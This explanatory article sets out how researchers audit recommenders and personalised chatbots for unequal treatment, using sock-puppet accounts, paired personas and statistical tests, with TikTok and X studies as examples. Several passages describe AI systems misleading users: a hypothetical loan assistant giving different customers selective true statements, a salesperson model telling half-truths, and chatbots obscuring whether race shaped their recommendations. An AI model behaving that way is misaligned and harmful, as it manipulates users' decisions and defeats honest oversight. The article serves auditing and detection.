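# Auditing what recommenders and chatbots show to different users: sock-puppet and paired-persona tests

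## Why checking each output separately can miss unequal treatment of users

Sock-puppet audits and paired-persona tests are experiments that check whether an automated system treats some users differently from others. Researchers create artificial users who differ in one respect, such as age, have them use the system, and compare what each one receives.

The systems in question are mostly recommenders and personalised chatbots. A recommender selects items from a large stock and ranks them for each user, such as posts in a social network's news feed or films on a streaming service. A personalised chatbot writes new answers and adapts them to the information it has about the user, such as the conversation so far, a stored profile or a stated job. A signal is any attribute of the user that the system can see or infer, such as a declared birth date.

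The obvious way to supervise a recommender or chatbot is to check its outputs one at a time against per-output rules, which an inspector can apply to a single answer or video without looking at any other. Examples are rules against false statements, graphic violence and instructions for making weapons. These rules catch many problems, because a false statement is a fault whoever receives it. But unequal treatment is a difference between what one person gets and what another gets, so an inspector can't detect it from a single output.

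### The loan example

Suppose that a bank's assistant draws on ten statements about a loan, all of them true.

| Advantages | Risks |
|---|---|
| The first-year interest rate is below the market average. | The rate can rise after the first year. |
| The money arrives within two working days. | Each late payment costs a fixed fee. |
| The borrower may skip one payment a year. | Interest keeps building up over a skipped payment. |
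| Early repayment is free. | Missed payments go on the borrower's credit record. |
| The lender asks for no collateral. | Over the full term the borrower repays half as much again as the sum borrowed. |

Suppose two customers with the same finances ask a chatbot, in the same words, whether the same loan is a good idea. Customer A receives the loan's five advantages, and customer B receives its five risks. A will probably take the loan and B will probably decline it, but a fact-checker who reads either answer alone will find five true statements and pass it.

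The problem is in the assistant's cross-user selection policy, the rule by which a system decides which content goes to which user. That rule may be written or learned, so the unequal treatment doesn't require anyone at the bank to have written an instruction to reassure A and alarm B. If the bank trained the assistant on records of which answers led which customers to sign, the assistant could have learned the pattern from them.

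Suppose two banks each use an assistant that tells a customer either the advantages or the risks of a product. The first bank's assistant chooses at random. The second bank's assistant gives the advantages to customers under forty, who make up half of its customers, and the risks to everyone else. After a thousand conversations, each bank has given each answer about five hundred times. An inspector who reads the answers without knowing who received them must reach the same verdict on both banks, however strict the rule, even though only the second treats customers differently by age. Checking the answers one by one misses this difference because it ignores which customers received which answer.

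Even with the names restored, an inspector who learns that A is 33 and received the advantages doesn't know what A would have received at 60. A's earlier messages may have been more hopeful than B's, or the assistant's answers may vary by chance. Only a comparison that changes the age while keeping the question and circumstances the same can show whether age caused the difference.

A better per-output rule would not fully solve the problem. The bank could require every answer to mention risks as well as advantages, which is probably worth doing and would catch this example, since each answer leaves out half the facts. But every answer leaves something out, so the rule has to allow some omissions, and the assistant can still omit different facts for different users. If an answer may omit any three of the ten statements, the assistant can drop three risks for A and three advantages for B, and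 both answers pass. The rule hardly makes sense for a recommender, since nobody expects one video to be balanced.

Selective presentation has done harm before, even when nothing shown was false, but those cases were easier to spot. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) begins with SABRE, the flight reservation system that American Airlines ran for travel agents. Airline staff noticed that agents tended to take the first flight listed, so they chose ranking criteria that favoured American's own flights. Agents and competitors saw that the top result was often an American flight that was much longer and more expensive than the alternatives, and antitrust investigations followed. SABRE favoured the same airline from one screen to the next, so a single attentive agent could suspect something. When a system treats users differently, each screen may look normal on its own.

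### Misleading with true statements

Psychologists call what happens to customer A paltering, which *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines as "the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression". The paper distinguishes it from lying by commission, which uses false statements, and from lying by omission, in which the liar passively leaves a relevant fact unmentioned or a mistaken belief uncorrected. In one of its examples, a firm's sales have grown for ten years, but its negotiator expects them to be flat next year. Asked about next year, the negotiator replies that sales have grown consistently for ten years.

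In one experiment, a true but misleading answer harmed sellers nearly as much as a lie. Eighty students each played the owner of a piece of land and negotiated face to face with a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth $36–44 million for ordinary housing and more than $60 million for commercial development, which the buyer planned. When the seller asked about these plans, some buyers told the truth, some lied, and others paltered by answering that their firm had only ever developed residential property, which was true but irrelevant. Afterwards, 92% of the sellers who heard the truth believed that the buyer planned commercial development, compared with 8% of those who heard the palter and 3% of those who heard the lie. The lowest price that sellers would accept averaged $53.6 million after the truth, $46.5 million after the palter and $45.2 million after the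 lie, and the last two did not differ significantly.

In the same experiment, sellers in the three groups showed no significant difference in how much they trusted the buyer until the researchers revealed the buyer's plans. People who receive a palter don't seem to feel misled. A bank that waits for complaints about its assistant may therefore wait a long time, because A sees a helpful list and never sees B's.

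A ban on lying may not help much either, because it still allows paltering (misleading people with true statements), which people chose more often than lying in an online experiment by Rogers and colleagues. The 550 participants imagined selling a used car with a history of breakdowns. Some could choose between the truth and a lie, others between the truth and a palter. Of those who could palter, 71% did, compared with 55% of those who could lie, even though the lie offered the better chance of a sale.

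Questions have arisen about some other papers by Francesca Gino, one of the co-authors. According to Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, three of her four co-authors on this paper say she took no part in data collection for either experiment described here, and the fourth does not know.

Psychologists describe paltering as involving a speaker who intends to mislead, and it is far from clear that a chatbot has any such intention. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception by language models, avoids this problem by describing the behaviour first. Its category of "pragmatic distortion" covers technically true statements that mislead through framing or selective emphasis, with separate entries for systems that use such statements to pursue a goal and systems that merely produce them. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) considers a case similar to the loan assistant's, in which a language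 model deployed as a salesperson has full knowledge of a product's weaknesses and tells customers half-truths to close the sale. The paper concludes that analysing outputs is not enough and examines the model's internal workings. Outsiders can seldom do that, but they can compare what different users are told without having to establish intent.

### From paired testers to algorithm audits

Comparing how different people are treated is a method decades older than recommenders and chatbots. Turner and James (2015), in *Discrimination as an Object of Measurement*, trace it to American community groups of the 1950s, which sent pairs of testers to the same landlord or agent to ask about the same type of home. The organisers matched the testers on income and housing needs, so that race was the only difference an agent could readily see, and each tester separately recorded what happened. In 1977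 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) used the method nationwide. According to HUD's *Measuring Racial Discrimination in American Housing Markets* (1979), teams drawn from 300 Black and 300 white homeseekers answered newspaper advertisements in 40 metropolitan areas and completed 3,264 paired tests. It was not uncommon then for agents to tell Black testers that they had nothing available, and a single visit could at least suggest that kind of discrimination.

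By 2012 that had changed, and the discrimination that remained looks much like the loan assistant example. *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012* (Turner, Santos and colleagues, 2013) reports on more than 8,000 paired tests in 28 metropolitan areas. Minority testers were generally as likely as their white partners to get an appointment and to hear of at least one home. But Black renters learned of 11.4% fewer available units than equally qualified white renters, and Black buyers learned of 17.0% fewer homes than their white counterparts. The researchers found no significant difference for Hispanic buyers. An observer at one of these meetings would usually have seen an agent telling a customer about homes that were really on the market. The researchers found the shortfall by comparing the two testers' notes.

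Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, list several weaknesses of using human testers. No two people match in everything an employer might notice. Testers know the study's purpose and may unintentionally act in ways that produce the expected result. They are also expensive, so a study often relies on a few pairs, and one badly matched pair can drive the findings. The two economists instead sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés in reply to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago, randomly assigning each résumé a name that sounded distinctively white or distinctively African American. Applicants with white-sounding names needed about 10 résumés to get one callback, while the others needed about 15. Because the names were assigned at random, the gap can only have come from the names. No single rejection could have shown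 this, since an employer who ignored Lakisha Washington's résumé might have had many ordinary reasons.

According to teaching slides from Penn HCI, Latanya Sweeney found in 2013 that Google's ads were 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record for Black-sounding names than for white-sounding ones. A year later, Sandvig and colleagues proposed the audit study as a general method for online platforms. Much of their argument rests on the difference between a single instance and a pattern. They point out that one strange YouTube recommendation could have many causes, and that it becomes a problem if it is widespread.

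"Auditing Algorithms" (Sandvig et al., 2014) compares five ways to audit a platform: reading its code, asking users what they have seen, downloading pages in bulk, running fake accounts, and paying people to act as testers. The paper considers reading the code less useful than it might seem, because a ranking program will not contain a line telling it to discriminate by race, and what it does depends on the personal data it processes. Fake accounts give researchers control, but the paper considers them unworkable in many important cases because a program posing as a user might break the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A paid person making the same clicks probably would not, so the paper recommends paid testers, while admitting that this distinction seems absurd. Researchers have nonetheless continued to use fake accounts.

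The move to platforms also changed the target of audits. The early housing studies estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, so no particular landlord mattered much. An algorithm audit usually targets one company, and Sandvig and colleagues expected organised opposition from companies, especially the guilty ones.

### What the auditor works with

An outside auditor normally has black-box access to a system, which means they can give it inputs and see its outputs but can't see how it works inside. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) stresses how hard personalisation makes such audits. The output depends on who is asking as well as on the question. Nobody can try every possible user, so an auditor has to choose a few carefully.

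On a live platform, researchers can use sock puppets, which are accounts they control and run as if they were ordinary users. In the YouTube audit in *Empire Amplifier* (2026), for example, each sock puppet was an automated Firefox browser, set to prefer the Kyrgyz language and running on a machine in Kyrgyzstan. It opened the homepage, searched, watched videos and recorded every recommendation that appeared. The researchers discarded each puppet after one run so that nothing could carry over into the next.

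A single sock puppet shows only what one kind of user might see. To show unequal treatment, an auditor needs paired personas, which are two synthetic users identical except for one attribute. In the loan example, these would be two customers with the same income, debts and question, one aged 33 and the other 60. The pair replaces the two testers in the agent's office. It also answers the old objection to human testers, because the auditor can make the two descriptions match word for word apart from the attribute being tested.

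Paired testing does not remove chance. A chatbot may answer the same question differently on Monday and on Tuesday. AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022) explains that nobody can run exactly the same experiment twice on a recommender, because it takes account of what its users did before. Researchers testing for housing discrimination had already met this problem, because another customer may rent the flat between the two testers' visits. In two metropolitan areas, their 2000 study sent three testers to the same agent, two of them of the same race. The difference in how the agent treated those two gave a direct estimate of how much treatment varied for non-racial reasons. Turner and James report that chance seemed to account for most, if not all, of the cases in which agents had favoured the minority tester.

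The equivalent for a recommender or chatbot is the same-persona control, in which auditors run two or more identical synthetic users side by side to measure how much outputs vary by chance. The difference between these users' outputs is the noise floor, which a real effect must exceed. If two copies of the 33-year-old customer receive lists that differ by three statements, then a three-statement gap between the 33-year-old and the 60-year-old is no evidence that age affected the lists.

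## Defining the difference the audit will test for

The concern that a bank's assistant is unfair to older customers is reasonable but too vague to test. It doesn't specify which customers to compare, which parts of the answers matter, or how large a gap counts as unfair. An auditor should settle these points before collecting data, because otherwise it is easy to search the results until some difference turns up.

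### Writing the concern as a comparison of two inputs

Cen and Shah (2021), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, give a standard form for such concerns, the counterfactual regulation, which requires a system to behave similarly under inputs x and x′ for every pair (x, x′) in a set S. An input is everything the system uses to choose content, such as a user's profile and history. The inputs can describe invented users, so the auditor doesn't need anyone's personal data.

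For the loan assistant, S could contain pairs of customers who differ only in age, one 33 and the other 60. The rule can also cover only some of the content. In one of Cen and Shah's examples, articles that give medical advice on COVID-19 should be similar for left-leaning and right-leaning users. A platform could obey that rule and still show the two groups different sports news.

The choice of S determines what the audit can find. An audit that changes only the birth date tests only the effect of that attribute. But a real 60-year-old probably also has a longer credit history, from which the assistant could infer the customer's age. Cen and Shah suggest that an auditor who worries about such proxies (attributes that carry the same information as the one being tested) could change them as well. This broadens the test but makes it harder to tell which attribute caused a difference.

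The words "for every pair" mean that a single failing pair fails the whole platform. Cen and Shah also allow a looser version, in which the platform passes if at least a chosen share of the pairs pass. In both versions, the auditor can see which pairs failed and therefore which cases to investigate.

### Decision robustness

The rule still needs a definition of "similarly". Two feeds can give the same impression without sharing any items, and a single different item can change the impression a feed gives. Cen and Shah argue that people want to regulate filtering because information influences decisions, so an auditor should judge how similar two feeds are by comparing their effects on users' decisions.

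Their standard is decision robustness, which they define using two hypothetical, identical people. One sees the content chosen for x and the other sees the content chosen for x′, and both then face the same choices, such as whether to take the loan. The system is decision-robust if, whatever the choices are, nobody could tell with high confidence from the two sets of decisions that the inputs were different. In the loan example, A's list would probably lead a person to sign and B's list would probably lead an identical person to refuse, so their decisions would reveal that the inputs were different.

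An auditor can't observe these decisions, because the two people are imaginary. Cen and Shah avoid this problem by noting that the input can affect decisions only through the content, so the content must contain at least as much information about the input as the decisions do. If a good enough test can't tell the two feeds apart, a test on the decisions couldn't either.

This makes the standard demanding enough to protect even the "most gullible user", Cen and Shah's term for a hypothetical person who believes exactly what the feed suggests. The test is built around that user. In their illustration, a platform shows children accurate weather forecasts but shows adults too many forecasts of rain, to encourage them to buy umbrellas. A person who always expects rain would carry an umbrella after seeing either feed, and so might a person who puts little trust in forecasts. The most gullible user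 would carry one only after seeing the adults' feed.

People may also object to unequal treatment that doesn't affect their decisions. For example, someone may resent receiving advertisements based on their sexual orientation even if the advertisements never change what they buy. The test would usually detect this too, because it compares the content itself.

### The test, step by step

The test treats a feed as m items that the system draws at random from a probability distribution. The distribution's parameters, such as its average and spread, may depend on the input. The auditor then follows four steps.

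1. Run the system on x and on x′, and collect m items from each.
2. Estimate the parameters from each feed, which gives two estimates, θ₁ and θ₂.
3. Square the gap between the estimates and weight it by the Fisher information, I, which measures how precisely a feed reveals the parameters.
4. Fail the platform on this pair if the result reaches a threshold:

(θ₁ − θ₂)ᵀ I(θ₁) (θ₁ − θ₂) ≥ (2/m) × χ²ᵣ(1 − ε)

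Here r is the number of parameters and ε is the false-positive rate, the chance that the weighted gap exceeds the threshold and fails a system that treats the two inputs identically. The term χ²ᵣ(1 − ε) is a quantile of the chi-squared distribution, which describes how large a sum of r squared random errors tends to be. The factor 2/m appears because both estimates contain error, which shrinks as the feeds get longer.

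The formula is much simpler with one parameter. Suppose that the auditor asks the assistant about the loan 50 times as the 33-year-old and 50 times as the 60-year-old, each time in a fresh conversation. The auditor scores every answer from 0 (only risks) to 100 (only advantages). Suppose also that the scores follow a normal distribution with a known spread, the standard deviation σ, so that only the average is unknown. The Fisher information is then 1/σ². With ε at 5%, the chi-squared quantile is 3.84, and the platform fails if

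(gap between averages)² / σ² ≥ (2/50) × 3.84 = 0.154

Taking the square root gives a limit of about 0.39σ, and the platform fails when the averages differ by more than that. If σ is 20 points, the limit is 7.8 points, so averages of 58 and 49 would fail, while averages of 55 and 49 would pass.

That limit applies to one pair of customers. If the auditor tests 20 independent pairs, with a 5% false-positive rate for each, a perfectly fair assistant has about a 64% chance of failing at least once. A later paper, *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (Cen, Mądry and Shah, 2023), caps the false-positive rate for each of n inputs at 1/n, so that the rates add up to no more than one. An auditor who wants a total of 5% over 20 pairs would use 0.25% for each. The limit in the example then rises from 0.39σ to about 0.60σ, or 12 points. Testing more pairs makes it harder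 to detect a moderate difference in any one of them, unless the auditor also collects more answers.

### Why a pass is not proof of equality

The test starts by assuming that the assistant treats the two inputs identically, and it fails the platform only on strong evidence against this. A pass means that the evidence of a difference was too weak. If the assistant favoured the 33-year-old by 4 points on average, it would still pass about 83% of the time with 50 answers per input and a standard deviation of 20 points.

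*Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (Huleihel and Refael, 2022) uses tolerant testing, which makes a pass more meaningful. The auditor chooses two gaps in advance, one small enough to accept and a larger one that the test must catch. The test must distinguish systems below the smaller gap from systems above the larger one, with a stated probability of being right, but it may pass or fail a system in between. An auditor of the loan assistant might accept a gap of 2 points and require the test to catch a gap of 8. A pass would then be good evidence that the gap is below 8 points, which the bank's customers could understand. Tolerant testing also forces the auditor to say openly how much inequality is tolerable, and I suspect that is one reason people avoid it.

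Cen and Shah prove that the false-positive rate stays at or below ε as the number of items grows without limit. For a feed of 50 items, this guarantee is only approximate, except in simple cases like the normal example above. The proof also requires each item to be an independent draw from the same distribution. Fresh conversations with a chatbot come fairly close to that, but a recommender's feed often does not, because the system may avoid repeating itself or follow one video with a similar one. Huleihel and Refael instead use a model in which each item depends on the one before. They also object that an uncooperative platform can behave well on the day of a one-time test and not afterwards.

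The auditor must also choose the right family of distributions. In the worked example, the auditor estimated only an average. Suppose the 33-year-old always receives a balanced answer scoring 50, while the 60-year-old receives only advantages half the time and only risks the other half. Both averages are 50, so the assistant passes, although no 60-year-old gets a balanced answer. A family that included the spread as a second parameter would reveal the difference. Cen and Shah recommend trying several families and warn that someone could deliberately make the rule ineffective through their choice of the features that describe the content.

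Even with a suitable family, more varied content passes more easily. The limit in the example is a multiple of σ, so a 9-point gap fails when σ is 20 but passes when σ is 25. Cen and Shah welcome this because it gives platforms a reason to show people a wider range of views. They argue that if left-leaning and right-leaning users both see medical advice from both sides, their decisions will differ less. That seems plausible for news, but in the loan example the bank could keep the whole 9-point advantage for one age group and pass by making its answers more erratic.

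The two groups of researchers also disagree about whose experience should decide an audit's result. Huleihel and Refael would average a platform's influence over many users. They argue that a rule built around the most gullible user would prevent everyone from gradually changing their mind, and could cause constant false alarms because that user may be unrealistically gullible. Cen and Shah test each pair separately because good average results can hide poor treatment of a minority. For an audit of unequal treatment, Cen and Shah's reason seems stronger. An assistant that badly misleads 2% of its customers could look harmless on average, even though the audit is meant to find those customers.

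### Separating the signal from the behaviour

A pair of synthetic users can differ in the information the system has about them, in how they act, or in both. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* writes this distinction as two expressions. In both, Y is the outcome the auditor measures, such as the share of toxic posts in a feed, and E means its expected value. S is the signal, such as a declared age, and π is the behaviour policy, the rule that determines what a synthetic user watches, likes, follows or asks.

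The policy-conditional signal response changes the signal and keeps the behaviour policy fixed:

E[Y | S = s₁, π] − E[Y | S = s₀, π]

It answers the question "Does the system treat the same behaviour differently when the declared age changes?" The other expression compares two users who differ in both respects, and it can be called the combined difference:

E[Y | S = s₁, π = π₁] − E[Y | S = s₀, π = π₀]

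The combined difference shows whether two kinds of user receive different things, and according to the paper, most existing audits measure it. Real people's behaviour is correlated with their age, and researchers usually script a sock puppet to behave like the type of user it represents. The paper calls this comparison "not invalid", but points out that it mixes the system's response to the signal with its response to the behaviour.

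Suppose 33-year-olds tend to ask the loan assistant hopeful questions ("Could this help me move house?") and 60-year-olds cautious ones ("What could go wrong?"). An auditor tries every combination of age and question type and records what share of the statements in the answers describe advantages.

| | Declared age 33 | Declared age 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Hopeful questions | 70% | 60% |
| Cautious questions | 40% | 30% |

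The combined difference between a typical 33-year-old and a typical 60-year-old is 70 − 30 = 40 percentage points. The signal response is only 10 points, whichever way the customer asks. The other 30 points come from the difference in their questions. On a live system, the signal response may differ from row to row. In the paper's experiment on the social network X, it varied from one persona to another.

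If a law forbids the bank to use age, the auditor wants to measure the signal response. An auditor who used the combined difference would blame the bank for answering different questions differently, which any useful assistant must do.

The combined difference is the better measure when the concern is what a group actually receives, whatever the reason. If the bank deletes birth dates from the assistant's data, the signal response drops to zero, but typical 60-year-olds still hear 30 points fewer advantages than typical 33-year-olds. That may be harmless, since people who ask about risks should hear about risks. But the assistant may also be inferring age from the way people write, and an auditor who keeps the wording fixed would miss this. A regulator who wants to know whether teenagers see more videos about extreme dieting than adults do also needs the combined difference, because the answer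 matters even if the teenagers' own clicks are part of the cause.

The combined difference depends on the auditor's assumptions about how each group behaves. If the scripts make 60-year-olds more timid than they really are, the audit will report a gap that the auditor partly created. The signal response is less exposed to this problem because both users follow the same script.

The two users can act differently even though they follow the same behaviour policy. If a recommender shows the supposed 60-year-old more posts about illness, the policy may lead that user to like more of them, and the recommender will then supply still more. The signal response includes these knock-on effects. Auditors usually want them included, because real users would experience them too.

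### Deciding which differences are permissible

A difference that the audit detects may be helpful. A 60-year-old who asks about a ten-year loan benefits from hearing that the repayments may continue into retirement, but a 33-year-old has little use for that information. An assistant that gave both customers the same answer would pass a test that requires identical answers, but it would serve one of them worse.

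Researchers have not agreed on when adapting to a user's demographic traits counts as personalization and when it counts as bias. In *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026) studied speech models, language models that take spoken questions and can infer a speaker's likely age and gender from the voice. They point out that some benchmarks reward a model for adapting its answer to the speaker's gender when nobody asked it to, while others would count similar behaviour as bias. Their rule is that a model should adapt to demographic traits only when the user explicitly requests it.

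Even this rule needed judgement. The researchers were willing to define how answers to children should differ from answers to adults, because children's understanding is still developing. They declined to do the same for elderly speakers, because that would mean making assumptions about their abilities that might themselves be stereotypes. For gender, one of their tests checks whether a model picks the men's or the women's version of a product when the speaker asks it to choose based on their voice.

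Most of the eight speech models tested were poor at adapting to a speaker's age or gender on request when they had to infer it from the voice. Stating the speaker's group in text improved adaptation but also increased stereotypical responses. An auditor who measured only how well a system adapts would have called the extra information an improvement.

Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, add the user's disclosure of their race as a condition. They sent about 120,000 synthetic requests to seven chatbots, asking for recommendations of American universities or of neighbourhoods in three cities. Some requests stated the user's race, for example "keep in mind, I am Black". Others only hinted at it, through dialect or by mentioning an organisation associated with a racial group. They argue that people who state their race in this way probably want the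 chatbot to consider it, but that people who mention where they volunteer probably don't.

The chatbots adjusted their recommendations in both cases. Stating a race had the largest effect for Black, Hispanic and Asian users, who received places with higher shares of their own group. Mentioning an associated organisation or activity had a smaller but consistently significant effect, while dialect mattered only occasionally. When the researchers asked whether race had influenced the recommendations, the chatbots' answers tended to obscure its influence, so a user who suspects stereotyping can't rely on asking the chatbot.

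A request does not make every adaptation acceptable either. To users who said they were Black, Llama 3.1 70B recommended neighbourhoods housing only 7.8% of the cities' Black residents, compared with over 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both models adapted to the same information, but Llama seems to have associated Black people with a much narrower range of neighbourhoods.

Exploitation needs separate treatment because it doesn't depend on stereotypes. The umbrella scheme exploits adults even if the platform's beliefs about them are accurate. In the loan example, the assistant may have correctly learned that customers under forty sign more often when they don't hear about the risks. Even if customer A had asked for advice suited to a 33-year-old, that would be a request for relevant information, and A would presumably object to not being told about the five risks.

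For the loan audit, a sensible rule would allow the assistant to adapt an answer if the customer asks or if different facts apply at different ages, and would require it to explain the adaptation. The rule would forbid the assistant to omit a fact that applies equally to both customers and could change their decision. This is less strict than Ambilduke and colleagues' rule, which would forbid the unrequested remark about retirement. It is also harder to apply, because someone has to decide which facts apply equally.

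The auditor can then build these decisions into the statement to test: "For every pair of customers who are identical except that one is 33 and the other is 60, the assistant should mention a similar share of the five risks." Remarks about retirement don't affect the result, because the auditor counts only the five risks. People who disagree with that choice can see it and object before the audit starts.

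### Comparing each user with their own unfiltered feed

Cen, Mądry and Shah propose a way to avoid much of this argument. They compare each user's feed with the feed the same user would have seen without the platform's filtering, which they call the baseline feed. On a social network, this could be the posts from accounts the user follows, in reverse chronological order. The test is almost the same as before, with the filtered feed and the baseline feed in place of the feeds for x and x′. The platform fails if the two differ too much for any user tested.

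The main advantage of the user-driven baseline is that nobody has to define acceptable content. Cen and colleagues designed it for the United States, where free-speech protections make such definitions hard to enforce. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also prevents courts from treating platforms as the publishers of what their users post. Under this baseline, two people may see very different things because they chose to follow different accounts, and the platform is responsible only for what its own filtering adds or removes.

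This comparison can catch problems that a test of paired users can miss. The SABRE reservation system favoured American Airlines on every travel agent's screen, so two agents who ran the same search would have seen no difference. A comparison with a neutral list of flights would have exposed the bias.

The weakness of this baseline is that it includes whatever the user already follows. In an example from Cen and colleagues, a user enjoys conspiracy theories, so the baseline feed contains them and the platform can keep showing them and still pass. The researchers accept this as a drawback of giving users more control, and recommend having other rules as well. Using this baseline also means treating the choice to follow an account as consent, which is doubtful if the platform's own suggestions led the user to follow it.

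The auditor also needs a baseline feed. Cen and colleagues assume that the platform will provide it, but an outsider has to use whatever unfiltered view the platform offers. The audit of X compared each account's algorithmic feed with its chronological one. Its researchers caution that the algorithmic feed also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the comparison measures the whole effect of switching feeds and can't isolate the effect of ranking.

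Choosing a baseline is even harder for a chatbot, because there is no list of followed accounts to use. The nearest equivalent is the answer it gives when it has no information about the user. But Kantharuban and colleagues found that requests with no sign of the user's race produced recommendations much like those for White users. With these answers as the baseline, White users would seem to receive neutral treatment and everyone else special treatment. Comparing the 33-year-old directly with the 60-year-old avoids having to decide which is the normal customer.

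## Running paired accounts on a recommender

A recommender builds each feed largely from the account's past activity, so an auditor has to give two accounts similar histories, run both for days or weeks, and compare what they receive. Suppose the bank in the loan example also has an app with a feed of short videos about borrowing. To find out whether customers aged 33 and 60 get different feeds, an auditor would register accounts with different dates of birth and make them all behave the same way.

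### Setting the one signal that differs

The signal has to be something the platform reads. A date of birth is the simplest case, because platforms such as TikTok and X ask for one at registration. Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, used only date of birth to signal age when they compared the advertising that TikTok shows to minors and adults. Their minors were 16 or 17 and their adults 20 or 21. They avoided 18 because it is the borderline, and they kept the gap small so that any difference would reflect legal status rather than generational tastes. A small gap suits a question about a law on minors, but the auditor of the bank's feed needs a much wider one to study older customers.

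The platform is less certain to pick up other signals. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* signalled gender on X through the account's display name, and location through the US state from which the account appeared to connect. X asks for neither, so the researchers had to assume that it infers both. If X doesn't infer gender, for example, a test of its effect will find nothing, and the result will look the same as if X had inferred gender and ignored it.

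An auditor can also change a persona's description without changing the signal the platform receives. The X researchers gave each of their 14 personas a second location, but for one persona both locations were in California. The accounts signalled only their state, so X probably received the same information from both groups. Such accounts can serve as a same-persona control, but they can't be used to test the effect of location.

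Paired accounts should match in everything except the attribute being tested. Solarova and colleagues gave both accounts in a pair the same gender, interest and country. On X, they used profile pictures without people, such as landscapes, to avoid hinting at age or gender. The description that controlled each account's behaviour also kept the persona's original age, so an account registered as a 70-year-old could still behave like the 40-year-old it was copied from. This allows the comparison to isolate the effect of the birth date.

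### Seeding interests and checking that the platform has learned them

A recommender has little information about a new account, so auditors begin with seeding, a period of searching and watching that gives the account a recognisable interest. Solarova and colleagues seeded their accounts for one day. Each account searched for terms such as "makeup" or "skincare", and a language model, GPT-4.1, judged from the text attached to each video whether it matched the account's interest. The account watched matching videos to the end, liked them and bookmarked them. Seeding stopped after 25 relevant videos or after the model had judged 51 candidates, so that both accounts in a pair started with a similar history.

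Seeding can fail without any visible sign. In *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, Yan and Wu (2026) wanted TikTok to treat some accounts as left-leaning and others as right-leaning. In a pilot, the accounts passively watched many partisan videos, but this did not produce meaningful political personalisation. Yan and Wu then had the accounts search by name for well-known partisan channels, such as MSNBC or Fox News, and watch ten videos from each of five channels a day for three days, which worked much better. They think this is because a search shows clear intent, whereas time spent watching is a noisy sign of interest.

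To check that the seeding had worked, the researchers requested the list of videos that TikTok would recommend to each account. They didn't play the videos, because that would have added to the account's history. They then labelled about 60 videos per account by hand. An account passed if more than 35% of its recommendations were political and videos from its own side outnumbered those from the other. Accounts that failed received up to two more days of training. Of the 20 accounts, 17 eventually passed, nine on the left and eight on the right. Left-leaning videos made up 45% of the recommendations to the left-leaning accounts, and right-leaning videos made up 5%. For the right-leaning accounts, 41% of recommendations were right-leaning and 6% were left-leaning.

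An audit of TikTok shows why such a check is useful, because the same seeding had very different results for different interests. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) seeded each account with 25 videos about one of four contested subjects, using eight accounts per subject. They waited a day for TikTok to take the interest into account, then used the feed for about an hour a day for 15 days. Over the whole period, the accounts seeded with US politics together received 5,117 videos about it, compared with 735 for flat-earth theories, 126 for vaccination and 6 for climate change.

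Pecher and colleagues see signs of suppression in the low numbers. They argue that popularity alone can't explain the gap, because hashtags about vaccination are roughly as popular as hashtags about US politics. They may be right, but their accounts also liked every cooking video that appeared, because the design included cooking as a neutral interest. Cooking gradually took over the feeds of accounts that saw few videos on their other interests. From six climate videos, an auditor can't tell whether TikTok learned the interest and withheld the videos, or never learned it. Preliminary experiments had suggested that 25 videos were enough for seeding, and they clearly were for US politics, but an auditor needs to check separately for each interest that the seeding worked.

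Dropping the accounts that fail the check limits the results to users whom the platform has profiled successfully. That is reasonable for Yan and Wu, who wanted to know what TikTok does once it has recognised a user's politics. In an audit of age, it could hide a difference in treatment. If the feed adapted to the interests of 33-year-olds more readily than to those of 60-year-olds, an auditor who discarded the failures would remove that difference from the data. It seems safer to report how many accounts passed in each group and to repeat the main comparison with the failures included.

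### Running the pair together and keeping runs apart

A platform's recommendations change with the news, the season and the hour. Solarova and colleagues ran both accounts in each pair in parallel, for an hour-long session each day, so that one could not receive morning content while the other received evening content. Pecher and colleagues could not do this for all their comparisons. They ran most of their accounts in September 2025 and added four in January 2026, seeded with both sides of US politics. These four received mostly left-leaning videos. The researchers caution that events in the United States at the time may partly explain this. Comparing the four with the September accounts can't show whether that is so, because the two groups were seeded differently as well as run in different months.

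Each side of the comparison also needs several identical accounts as same-persona controls. Yan and Wu had eight or nine per side, so they could compare differences between left- and right-leaning accounts with differences among accounts on the same side. Solarova and colleagues had only one account for each combination of age and interest, which matters a good deal for their results.

Carry-over is the effect of one run on the next. An auditor can't test an account as a 17-year-old and then change its birth date to test it as a 20-year-old, because the second feed would still reflect the first run. Using a new account for each run avoids this.

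Carry-over can also occur within a run if the same account is used for two measurements. On X, every account alternated between the For You feed, chosen by the platform's algorithm, and the Following feed, which shows posts from followed accounts in reverse chronological order. A like in one feed might have changed the other, so the researchers recalculated their results for the first day, the first week and the first two weeks. Polarising posts were 48% more common in the For You feed than in the Following feed on the first day and 33% more common over the first week, and the gap then stayed about the same. If the feeds had kept influencing each other, the gap should have kept shrinking. Lasting contamination is therefore unlikely, but the feeds could still have mixed fully within the first week. Any mixing would probably have made the feeds more alike, so the true gap could be larger than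 the reported one.

### Logging the feed and the lost accounts

The auditor should record every item the platform shows, including those the account skips, because a log of only the watched videos would partly measure the account's own choices. On X, the researchers saved each post's text, author, time, and like and reply counts, along with the feed it appeared in and how the account responded.

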